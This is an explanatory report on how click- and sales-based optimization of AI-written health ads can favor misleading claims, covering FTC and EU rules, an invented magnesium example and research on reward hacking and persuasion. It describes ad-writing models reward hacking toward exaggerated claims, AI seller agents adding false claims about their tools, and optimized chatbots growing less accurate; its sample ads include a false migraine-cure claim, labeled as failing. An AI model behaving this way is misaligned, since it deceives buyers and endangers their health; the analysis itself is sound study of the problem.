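# Conversion optimization of AI-written advertising and misleading health claims

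## How ads are optimized and what makes a health claim misleading

Conversion optimization means using the clicks or purchases each version of an advertisement earns to decide which versions to choose, fund or train a model on. Advertisers tested headlines against each other long before language models existed, but language models let them test many more versions. A seller can now generate fifty versions of an ad in less time than a copywriter needs to write one, then use an advertising platform to find out which ones people click.

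This practice is more worrying for health products than for products like kettles, which buyers can easily judge for themselves. Buyers of a supplement often can't tell whether it did anything, even after finishing the bottle. Economists call such products credence goods. If stronger promises bring more clicks and nobody checks whether they are true, the winning ads may drift toward false promises. Much of the evidence on whether this happens comes from experiments with other products.

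### From product facts to a winning ad

A seller starts with product facts, such as those from a web page or data sheet. A language model turns them into several versions of an ad, called generated ad copy. Someone may review the copy before a platform, such as a search engine or social network, shows the versions to users and counts their actions.

Each showing of an ad is an impression. The click-through rate (CTR) is the share of impressions that lead to a click. A conversion is the action the seller wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up, and the conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to one. *Algorithmic Copywriting* (Youngmann, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft study of health ads, explains that an advertiser can usually ask the platform to optimize a campaign for any of these measures. The versions that do best on the chosen measure then get more of the budget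 or become examples from which the model learns.

The choice of measure can change which ad wins. Suppose a platform shows two ads 10,000 times each. Ad A gets 200 clicks and 12 purchases, and ad B gets 240 clicks and 9 purchases. B has the higher click-through rate, 2.4% to 2.0%, but A has more purchases. Neither result is conclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap in clicks that large about one time in twenty, and a difference of three purchases means very little. But clicks accumulate much faster than purchases, so a seller in a hurry has a practical reason to optimize for clicks even when the revenue comes from purchases.

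### Four levels of pressure

Sellers can use these numbers to optimize ads more or less aggressively. The mildest method is an A/B test, in which the platform splits the audience at random and shows each group one version of the ad. The seller then keeps the version that performs better.

A bandit algorithm (named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines) shifts impressions and budget toward whichever version is ahead while the test is still running. It shows the other versions now and then in case the early lead was luck. This wastes less money on weak ads than an A/B test does. Both methods can only pick from versions somebody has already drafted, so if all of those are honest, the winning ad will be too.

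That limit no longer applies once the results are used to write new ads. In prompt rewriting, the seller or a second model edits the instructions based on the results. For example, if an ad about energy won, the new instructions might ask for ten more that lead with energy. The ad-writing model itself stays the same, so restoring the old prompt undoes the change. But each round starts from the previous round's winner and can add new claims.

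Fine-tuning on results changes the model most, because it adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. A claim the model learns to make in one product's ads can then appear in ads for another product, where it may be false. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) surveys several fine-tuning methods. Some researchers build a reward model that predicts a text's click-through rate (CTR), then use reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model to produce texts with high predicted CTRs. Others take pairs of ads with different CTRs and train the model to favor the ad with the higher CTR, or to rewrite the other ad into it. Meta has since trained an ad-writing model on real click data.

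Youngmann and colleagues applied the rewriting approach to health ads, training a model on 114,000 ads from Microsoft's platform. The model's versions drew 32% more clicks on average than the human-written originals. They were also more positive and exciting in tone and contained more calls to action. The researchers wanted to help health authorities reach people, and they point out that good ad performance is not the same as healthier behavior.

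In their survey, Murakami and colleagues also describe an ad-writing model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2021 with a reward designed to discourage attractive phrases, such as "free shipping", that the source text did not support. Without that reward, the share of ads with unsupported claims rose significantly. These claims are fabrications, meaning that they have no basis in the facts the model received. Free shipping is very different from a health benefit and much easier to check, but the same mechanism applies to both, since a phrase that attracts clicks in ads where it is true will also look attractive in ads where it isn't.

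### What US and EU rules require

In this report, a misleading health claim is a statement or implication about health that is false, lacks adequate evidence, or leaves out what a buyer needs to know. This definition closely follows US advertising law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in the United States. Under its 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, an ad is deceptive if it contains a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. FTC staff first identify every claim the ad conveys, then ask what evidence the seller has for each.

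To identify an ad's claims, FTC staff look at the "net impression" created by its words, pictures and product name together. The seller is responsible for what the ad implies as much as for what it states. In one of the staff's examples, an ad for a supplement called "Cold Away" mentions only immunity and a healthy nose and throat in winter, next to pictures of people sneezing. FTC staff treat this as a claim that the supplement prevents colds. Adding "may" or "helps" doesn't fix such an ad, because the FTC considers these words too vague to tell consumers that the evidence is weak. This matters for AI-written ads because language models use both words freely.

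An ad can also be misleading when most people read it correctly. A disclosure has failed if a significant minority still take away a misleading claim after seeing it. *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, by lawyers at King & Spalding, reports that in practice the FTC has found shares from 10% to 22% sufficient. The seller's intent doesn't matter, so it is no defense that a model wrote the line.

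Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a claim. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Qualified experts must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, using methods accepted in their profession. There must also be enough good research to support the claim when considered with everything else known on the subject. The FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials in humans, and customers' own reports are never enough. In another of the FTC's examples, more than 75% of surveyed customers reported better memory after taking a supplement, but the survey does not show that the supplement works. Similarly, an ad's strong sales are not evidence that its claim is true.

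The evidence also has to exist before the ad runs. A seller who lets a platform test fifty generated versions needs evidence for every objective claim in all fifty before any of them is shown.

The guidance is the FTC staff's reading of the law and doesn't have the force of law. Xlear, a company that sells a sinus product, sued for a declaration that the FTC Act doesn't require advertisers to substantiate their claims. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) report in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* that a federal judge in Utah dismissed the suit as premature. The standard therefore remains in place, but the court did not decide whether the FTC has the authority to impose it.

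Another agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is mainly responsible for supplement labels and distinguishes two kinds of claim. A structure/function claim describes an effect on the body's structure or workings, such as "supports the immune system". A disease claim promises to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. According to the FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*, sellers can put structure/function claims on a label without approval if they have evidence for them, notify the agency and print a disclaimer. Disease claims require prior approval. The two can be hard to tell apart, according to the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002). For example, the product name "Soothing Sleep" could amount to a claim to treat insomnia, unless the labeling makes clear that it refers to something like occasional sleeplessness. The FTC does not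 rely on this distinction when it judges advertising. If a structure/function phrase leads people to expect relief from a disease, the seller needs evidence that the product provides it.

In the European Union, sellers may make only health claims that are on the EU's authorized list. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) defines a health claim as one that "states, suggests or implies" a link between a food and health, and it counts supplements as foods. Even an authorized claim must not be used in a false, ambiguous or misleading way. A vague reference to general good health needs a specific authorized claim beside it. A claim that is illegal in the EU is therefore not necessarily misleading, since it can be true but unauthorized.

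### One supplement, five ads

An invented magnesium supplement shows how these rules divide up actual copy. One capsule a day provides 200 mg, enough for the product to count as a source of magnesium under EU rules. The seller has good evidence that correcting a magnesium deficiency relieves the fatigue it causes, but has run no trials of the capsule. The rest of the fact sheet comes from the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements, part of the US National Institutes of Health:

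- Fatigue is one symptom of magnesium deficiency. Low intake causes no obvious symptoms in the short term.
- Magnesium matters for healthy bones.
- Magnesium can interfere with the absorption of some antibiotics, and of bisphosphonates (drugs for osteoporosis), if people take them too close together.
- Adults should stay below 350 mg a day from supplements and medicines unless a health care provider advises otherwise. High intakes can cause diarrhea, nausea and cramping.
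- In several small studies, magnesium modestly reduced how often people had migraines. The question needs more research.

| Version | Ad copy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Magnesium contributes to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue. Expect a difference only if you have a deficiency. On antibiotics or osteoporosis drugs? Ask a pharmacist about timing." | Passes: the copy limits the benefit to those who can expect it and discloses the interaction | Passes: authorized wording with an honest qualification |
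| Vague | "Magnesium for everyday wellness. Feel good again." | Uncertain: the answer depends on what readers think the ad promises | Fails: no specific authorized claim accompanies the general one |
| Exaggerated | "Always tired? Get your energy back in seven days." | Fails: the copy extends the benefit to all tired people and invents the seven days | Fails: the promise goes well beyond the authorized claim |
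| Risk-omitting | "Over 60? Magnesium contributes to the maintenance of normal bones. Take one every morning with your other pills." | Fails: the copy leaves out the interaction with osteoporosis drugs | Doubtful: authorized wording, but the whole ad may mislead |
| False cure | "Cures migraine. Throw away your prescription." | Fails: an unapproved disease claim that the evidence contradicts | Fails: false, and not an authorized claim |

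The accurate ad's opening sentence is one of ten magnesium claims listed in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), none of which mentions migraine or sleep. In Europe the seller could use that sentence without the qualification after it, but in the United States this would be risky. The FTC gives the example of a supplement that relieves fatigue caused by a mineral deficiency, advertised to the general public, fewer than 2% of whom have the deficiency. It wants the ad to make clear that only that small group is likely to feel less tired.

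The risk-omitting ad is probably the hardest of the five to catch. Its one statement about magnesium is true and appears on the EU list, so a reviewer or program that checked each claim against the fact sheet could easily approve it. But some people over 60, the ad's audience, take bisphosphonates, and the ad tells them to swallow the capsule at the same time. The FTC's guidance includes a close parallel, in which the seller of a herbal sleep aid that is safe alone but weakens common drugs for anxiety and depression should disclose the interaction. EU law is looser on this point because it lets required warnings appear on the label rather than in the ad, although the general ban on misleading claims still applies.

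An ad's CTR does not reflect any of the verdicts in the table. An optimizer that receives only clicks will rank the five ads by clicks, and if the ad with the cure claim comes first, it gets the budget. AI researchers call a related failure reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in ways that defeat its purpose. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of dirt it picks up can raise its score by emptying its bin onto the floor and picking the dirt up again.

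A cure claim that scores highest is reward hacking in this sense if the seller asked for ads that are honest and also sell, because the model raised its score without meeting the honesty requirement. If the seller cared only about sales, the score measured what the seller wanted, so the claim isn't reward hacking, but it still harms the buyer.

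## Theory: when selection by clicks or sales favors misleading claims

Choosing ads by clicks or sales raises the share of misleading ads only if they get more clicks or sales than accurate ones, and lowers it if they get fewer. Only data on buyers can settle whether false health claims sell better, but theory can show how much a given advantage grows under each kind of optimization.

### Budget that follows clicks

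The simplest case is a platform that keeps the same ads and moves impressions toward the ones people click. Biologists describe this kind of process with the Price equation, which George Price derived to show how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success

The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be more successful. For ads, let the trait be 1 if the ad is misleading and 0 if it is accurate. The trait's average is then the share of impressions that misleading ads receive. An ad's success is its CTR, because in this example the platform divides each round's impressions in proportion to the previous round's clicks.

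Suppose misleading ads start with 20% of impressions and have a CTR of 3.6%, against 3.0% for accurate ads. The average CTR is then 3.12%. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is the product of the two shares and the gap in CTR, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096 percentage points. Dividing by the average CTR gives 0.031, so the misleading share rises from 20% to 23% in one round.

The advantage compounds because each round multiplies the ratio of misleading to accurate impressions by 3.6/3.0, or 1.2. After ten rounds the misleading share is about 61%, and after twenty it is about 91%. If the misleading ads had a CTR of 2.7% instead, their share would fall to 8% after ten rounds.

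The example holds both CTRs fixed, which is probably unrealistic over many rounds. Readers who see the same miracle claim everywhere may stop clicking on it, so its advantage would shrink as its share grows.

It also assumes that the ads never change. The full Price equation has a second term for changes between rounds, which matters once a model starts rewriting the winning ads. If rewriting turned 2% of accurate ads into misleading ones each round, the misleading share would rise from 20% to 35% in ten rounds even if both kinds got the same number of clicks. That increase would come from careless writing rather than optimization, but a company that looked only at the rising share could easily confuse the two.

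### Picking the best of many drafts

A seller can also select among drafts before any ad runs. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n drafts, a reward model predicts each draft's CTR, and the seller runs the draft with the highest predicted CTR.

Suppose that drafts' scores and how misleading they are follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in each) with a correlation of 0.2, and that the most misleading 2% of drafts are deceptive. The highest-scoring of ten random drafts scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so it is on average about 0.31 standard deviations more misleading than a typical draft (0.2 × 1.54). Because the threshold for deception is far out in the tail, this small shift roughly doubles the chance that the winning draft is deceptive, from 2% to about 4%. With a hundred drafts, the chance is about 6%.

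| Correlation between score and misleadingness | One draft | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 18% |

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. The score accounts for only 4% of the variation in how misleading the drafts are, so a seller who plotted the two would see little pattern.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption that matters most in the tail, where the cure claims are. If the score jumps for outright cure claims but barely changes between mild and moderate exaggeration, the same correlation of 0.2 would produce more misleading winners than the table shows.

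### Training with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning changes which ads the model writes. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its ad-writing model. The training objective is a reward based on predicted click-through rate, minus a penalty for length and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL penalty grows as the trained model's probabilities for different texts move away from the original model's. No term in the objective measures accuracy, although advertisers choose which of the model's suggestions to run.

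Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show where such training ends up if it fully succeeds. The trained model gives each text a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward ÷ b)

where b is the weight of the KL penalty. If every misleading ad scores d higher than every accurate one, training multiplies the odds of a misleading ad by exp(d/b). Starting from 2%, the misleading share becomes about 5% when d/b is 1, 29% when it is 3, and 75% when it is 5. An engineer may choose b simply to keep the text fluent, but the same number decides how far a small advantage in predicted clicks changes the model's honesty.

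Because the formula is exponential, a few very successful claims can matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten misleading ads have no advantage and the tenth has an advantage of 3b, so the average advantage is 0.3b. If every misleading ad had that average advantage, the misleading share would rise from 2% to 2.7%. With the uneven advantages, it rises to 5.6%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the one ad in ten that has an advantage. A seller who checked whether misleading ads score higher on average could miss this.

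Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty for departing from the original model, the best strategy is to write only the highest-scoring text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a similar collapse when the penalty is very small, because as the penalty shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model. The seller would then get nearly the same ad every time, and the share of misleading ads would be close to either 0% or 100%.

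Noise in click data offers limited protection against misleading claims. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a common training method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. The method follows an equation much like that of natural selection. Bad answers die out if the grader approves them less often than good ones, and take over if it approves them more often. Noise mostly changes how long this takes. The paper confirms this switch in an experiment that used deliberately corrupted grades to train a small model to write Python code.

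In advertising, even a slight but consistent click advantage for misleading ads could therefore let them take over eventually. However, the core analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop the drift partway.

In both analyses, this kind of training changes only how often the model produces things it could already write, so a claim with zero probability stays at zero. This limit offers little protection in practice, because a language model rarely gives a fluent sentence like "cures migraine" a probability of exactly zero.

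### When predicted clicks stop predicting

Best-of-n selection and fine-tuning usually rely on a reward model's predictions, which can be wrong. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers call it over-optimization when raising the predicted score makes the real result worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in a series of experiments. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model took the place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first, then peaked and fell, even as the small models' scores continued to climb. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed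 the curve

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α sets the initial gain and β the later decline. The researchers chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

Random error alone can't explain the decline. If a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high-scoring texts partly selects those that scored well by luck. The real gain is smaller than predicted (half as large if quality and noise vary equally), but quality still goes up. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Meta's researchers added their length penalty because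 their model tended to write ads that were too long.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the original model, the large model's score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain from optimization grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget (how far the model may move from the original) or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The predicted dependence on data fitted well with their results from reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the achievable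 gain by only about 40%.

A platform with billions of impressions can therefore optimize harder than a small seller before its predictions fail. But more click data only brings predicted clicks closer to real ones. If misleading ads do get more clicks, optimizing with a better reward model will select them more reliably. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments could not capture cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

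### Is it reward hacking?

As with the magnesium cure claim, the answer depends on what the seller wanted the score to measure. Clicks can diverge from sales, sales from the advertiser's lasting lawful profit, and that profit from the buyer's welfare.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is usually a proxy for conversion rate, which they considered too noisy to train on. An ad that promises "your energy back in seven days" may attract many people who read the product page and leave without buying, and an advertiser that pays per click pays for all of those visits.

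Sales can also differ from lasting lawful profit, which is what remains after refunds, lost repeat business, fines and legal costs. A campaign with record sales can lead to a lawsuit months later.

In both cases the advertiser chose a measure that doesn't serve its own goal, so "reward hacking" is a reasonable name for the result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets two conditions for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true goal across the original model's outputs, and the optimized model must do worse on the true goal than the original. Clicks probably meet the first condition, since a dull ad gets neither clicks nor sales. An ad model that raised clicks but lowered sales would then be reward hacking, but one that raised sales by less than the seller hoped would not.

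*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier and much stricter definition, under which a proxy is hackable if some possible change in behavior would improve the proxy while making the true result worse. Almost every imperfect measure is hackable in this sense if the model's behavior can vary freely, and clicks certainly are. This shows that optimizing an ad writer for clicks could make the true result worse, without establishing that it will.

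A false claim that stays profitable after refunds and fines harms the buyer, and economists call this harm an externality. Profit and the buyer's welfare can therefore diverge even when profit is measured accurately.

The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of an insect repellent so weak that it has no effect on insects. Buyers lose everything they spend on it. Sellers end up gaining nothing either, because competition among them eliminates the profits from the fraud. Low profits in a market therefore don't mean that buyers are safe.

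The same split between sellers and buyers appeared in a recent experiment where both were AI agents. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write descriptions of real data tools and told them only to get their tool chosen more often. With all five models tested, sellers added claims about data that their tools usually failed to return. With the worst model, the descriptions became so alike that buyers picked tools largely by their position in the list, and their success rate on Amazon data fell from 89% to about 30%. The experiment tested software tools, not health products, but supplement ads could become alike in the same way if every brand promises more energy.

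The remedy depends on whether the term fits. A seller whose ads attract clicks but reduce sales has good reason to switch to a better measure, such as repeat purchases. But if false claims are profitable in the long run, a better measure of profit would only make the model better at finding them. In that case, someone other than the seller has to make false claims unprofitable.

### Why buyers can't easily punish false health claims

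Ordinary markets do punish some false advertising. In the simplest version of a formula that the economist Phillip Nelson gave in *Advertising as Information* (1974), profit is

margin per unit × first sales × (1 + chance of a repeat purchase) − advertising cost

Say each sale has a $10 margin, and an accurate ad brings 100 first sales. If half of those buyers buy once more, the profit before advertising costs is $1,500. A misleading ad that brings 120 first sales earns more than that only if over 25% of its buyers buy once more. If the product were canned tuna and the false claim were about taste, most buyers would notice at the first bite and not buy again, so the accurate ad would earn more.

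Nelson concluded that this pressure is enough to keep an ad truthful if believing the claim doesn't increase the profit from first sales, or if the producer can make the claim true at no cost. He thought that nearly all statements of what a product is for, such as that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs, would meet one of these conditions. Claims that a product is the best would not, since a seller has a reason to call its product the most soothing even if it is the least soothing.

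The claim "cures migraine" fails both conditions for the magnesium capsule. The claim attracts first-time buyers who believe it, and no manufacturer can make it true. Whether selection favors the claim then depends on whether buyers notice that the capsule doesn't cure migraine.

Nelson distinguished qualities that people can check before buying, like the style of a dress, from those they discover through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after use. According to an FTC working paper, personal experience works best as a guide to cheap, frequently bought products without hidden health or safety risks. A supplement may be cheap and frequently bought, but its interaction with a prescription drug is a hidden risk.

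If misled buyers can't tell that the capsule did nothing, half of them may buy again, as half of the accurate ad's buyers do. The misleading ad then earns $1,800, and counting repeat purchases makes it look even better than counting first sales alone. Some false claims may earn even more, because people tend to buy a remedy when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway. They may credit the capsule and order more.

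Refunds and reputation have the same weakness, because customers must conclude that a product failed before they ask for their money back, and reviewers are no better placed to judge. Refund requests and angry reviews may also take months to arrive, whereas a platform can pick a winning ad within days. Even then, they affect the optimizer only if someone adds them to the data.

Legal liability is stronger in principle because it doesn't depend on buyers noticing anything. A regulator can compare a claim with the evidence even if every customer is happy, but it has to find the ad first. In the example, the misleading ad earns $300 more than the accurate one, so a $30,000 penalty would remove the incentive only if the chance of paying it were above 1%. A seller that runs fifty generated versions, each to a small audience for a few days, may well face a lower chance than that on any one version.

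## Evidence from buyers: whether misleading health claims sell

The ideal test would randomly show people either an accurate or a misleading ad for the same supplement and count how many in each group bought it. Researchers can rarely vary a real product's claims this way, so they rely on consumer surveys, sales records from FTC cases, and experiments that measure beliefs or stated intentions. Most of this evidence suggests that plausible exaggerations attract buyers. The evidence on extreme claims is weaker and mixed.

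### Sales after the FTC ended false claims

Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, studied four products whose makers settled FTC charges between 2008 and 2010 over health claims. Kellogg's had advertised that its Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%. Dannon had claimed that Activia yogurt relieved irregularity and that the yogurt drink DanActive helped people avoid colds and flu. The makers of Airborne, a supplement, had said it was clinically proven to stop most colds early. All four products stayed on sale without the claims, so a fall in demand would suggest that the claims had helped sell them.

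The researchers used purchase records from a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 US households and controlled for prices, advertising and competing brands. They estimated that all four products were earning less four months after the FTC's order.

| Product | Fall in monthly revenue | As a share of an average month |
|---|---|---|
| Activia | $3.82 million | 12% |
| DanActive | $0.40 million | 16% |
| Frosted Mini-Wheats | $3.51 million | 28% |
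| Airborne | $3.63 million | 67% |

Similar products that buyers were unlikely to switch to, such as Quaker Oats and a brand of eye vitamins, had no significant drop at the same time.

These figures may overstate what the claims were worth, because buyers also learned from the national press that the companies had misled them. Rao and Wang could not separate the effect of this news from the effect of removing the claims. The timing suggests the news mattered. Kellogg's had stopped running the two TV ads at issue before the order, although the claim was still on the boxes, and Dannon had taken DanActive off national television almost two years earlier.

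The rise in Frosted Mini-Wheats sales before the order is better evidence, since no scandal was involved. Kellogg's introduced the attentiveness claim in January 2008 without changing the cereal. The cereal's market share rose until the order, then fell back to its old level by September 2010. The drop was sharpest among households that had never bought the cereal before the claim appeared. A claim that brings in new customers will perform well in conversion optimization on a platform that counts purchases within days.

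If the claim caused the whole temporary rise, it brought Kellogg's about $105 million in revenue. The company later agreed to a $4 million class-action settlement. The profit would have been smaller than the revenue, and something else may have contributed to the rise, but the claim could have earned Kellogg's many times what it cost, even though the FTC caught it.

Rao and Wang deliberately left out internet scams and products sold only online, which probably have more in common with today's mass-produced ads. Rao examined some of these in later work on ads disguised as news stories. The FTC ordered more than 35 fake news sites to shut down in 2011, according to the American Marketing Association's *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight Loss Berry* (2022). Traffic then rose at other sites with words like "acai" and "cleanse", as did transactions at ordinary retailers such as Amazon, according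 to Chicago Booth Review's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In*. The fake stories may have been diverting shoppers from legitimate sellers.

### Weight-loss ads that didn't increase use

The main contrary evidence comes from nonprescription weight-loss products. *The Effect of Deceptive Advertising on Consumption of the Advertised Good* (Cawley, Eisenberg and Avery, 2013) matched a large US consumer survey from 2000–2007 to the ads that ran in the magazines respondents read and during the shows they watched. It counted an ad as deceptive if it made any of seven claims that the FTC had called too good to be true, such as substantial weight loss no matter how much the customer eats. About 40% of the magazine ads and 25% of the television ads were deceptive by this definition.

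People exposed to more of these ads were no more likely to use the products. Among women watching their diet, 11.9% had used one in the past year, and exposure to ten more deceptive television ads changed that share by an estimated −0.18 to +0.06 percentage points. The average woman in the survey was exposed to about 18 such ads a year, so a large effect looks unlikely.

However, the data covered only which ads ran during a show, not whether anyone paid attention to them, and this kind of measurement error usually pulls estimates toward zero. The results also depended on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, by Cawley, Avery and Eisenberg (2013), linked deceptive ads to lower use among women and higher use among men.

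More importantly, the survey didn't ask which brand people used. A deceptive ad that won customers from a rival would leave total use unchanged, but an ad platform would still record each of those customers as a conversion. Cawley and colleagues assume this happened, since companies would otherwise have had little reason to pay for the ads. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no data to test it.

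The study also provides weak evidence that extreme claims can backfire. For every ten more deceptive statements women were exposed to in magazine ads, their chance of exercising was 3 points higher. The researchers suggest that some women recognized the claims as too good to be true and turned to other methods. But the average woman was exposed to only about two such statements a year in magazines, and the study found no clear effect among men. Men exposed to more deceptive statements on television were less likely to diet.

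### Milder claims in randomized experiments

Experiments on wording have tested much milder claims, the kind supplement sellers use every day. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed 2,239 US adults one of four fish oil labels. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements don't prevent heart attacks and strokes, but 54% of people who saw a label with no health claim thought the product would probably lower the risk of a heart attack. The words "supports heart health" raised this to 62.5%. Among people who didn't already take fish oil, they raised it more, from 43% to 56%.

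A disclaimer did little to prevent misunderstanding. The front of one label said that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", and smaller print on the back said that the research was not conclusive. Of the people who saw the label, 60% expected fish oil to protect against heart attacks.

The researchers repeated the test on another 2,164 adults with an invented supplement called Viadin H. About 40% of those who saw a label with a two-word heart-related claim thought the supplement would help prevent heart attacks, compared with about 20% of those who saw a brain-related label. An ad-writing model could therefore create a false impression using only phrases that sellers may legally put on a label.

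Berhaupt-Glickstein, Hooker and Hallman (2019), in *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products*, asked people what they intended to buy as well as what they believed. They showed 1,335 Americans aged 55 and over one of seven wordings of a claim that a drink reduces the risk of a disease. Half saw the claim made about green tea and cancer, and half about an invented juice and an invented disease. The FDA gives the evidence on green tea its lowest grade. It had rejected three of the wordings, written by a tea company, for overstating that evidence, for instance by calling it "credible but limited".

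The company's wordings made people think the evidence was stronger and increased purchase intentions more than the FDA's own wordings did. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a misleading health claim with an accurate one. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA's versions were also more technical, and readers may have preferred plainer language.

The wording explained only about 3% of the variation in people's intentions to buy green tea. Habits, such as whether they already drank it, mattered more. But an A/B test averages over thousands of people, so differences in their habits largely cancel out and the wording can still determine which ad wins.

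Many buyers also know too little about supplements to spot an exaggeration. *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements* (Wierzejska, Wiosetek-Reske and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 397 Polish adults in which more than 67% knew little or almost nothing about supplements. Only 4.8% knew that supplements are foods.

### How large the advantage might be

The theory section's first example assumed that misleading ads get 1.2 times as many clicks as accurate ones. The evidence so far makes an advantage of that size plausible. The claim "supports heart health" made non-users 1.3 times as likely to expect protection from heart attacks. The four products in Rao and Wang's study earned very roughly 1.1 to 3 times as much before the FTC's orders as after them.

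Both comparisons probably exaggerate the advantage of a misleading claim over an honest ad. The fish oil experiment compared a claim with no claim, and the FTC cases compared a claim with the same claim after it was publicly exposed. A magnesium seller who avoids false claims can still make a true one, which would win back some buyers.

None of the randomized experiments tested an outright cure claim, but the weight-loss study included outrageous claims and found no increase in use. Clicks may therefore rise as ads go from accurate to moderately exaggerated, then fall once the promises become absurd. If so, an optimizer would settle on claims that sound believable, which are also harder for reviewers to catch.

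### What happened to accuracy when chatbots became more persuasive

The largest study of how AI persuasion affects accuracy is about politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

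The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. On a subset of claims, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most effective of eight prompting strategies was to tell the model to focus on facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

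The team also tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was to fine-tune a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. This second method is the best-of-n selection described earlier, with changes of opinion in place of clicks. Hackenburg and colleagues report these effects, in percentage points:

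| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

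The first row is the most relevant to advertising. The reward model was trained only to predict persuasion, and selecting the most persuasive replies made the conversations slightly less accurate, even though nobody asked for less accurate replies. The GPT-4o comparison shows a much larger loss of accuracy, but the cause is unclear because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions.

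The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. A model with those settings would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

### Whether falsehood itself persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues think that inaccuracy was probably a byproduct of making more claims. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made conversations more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either.

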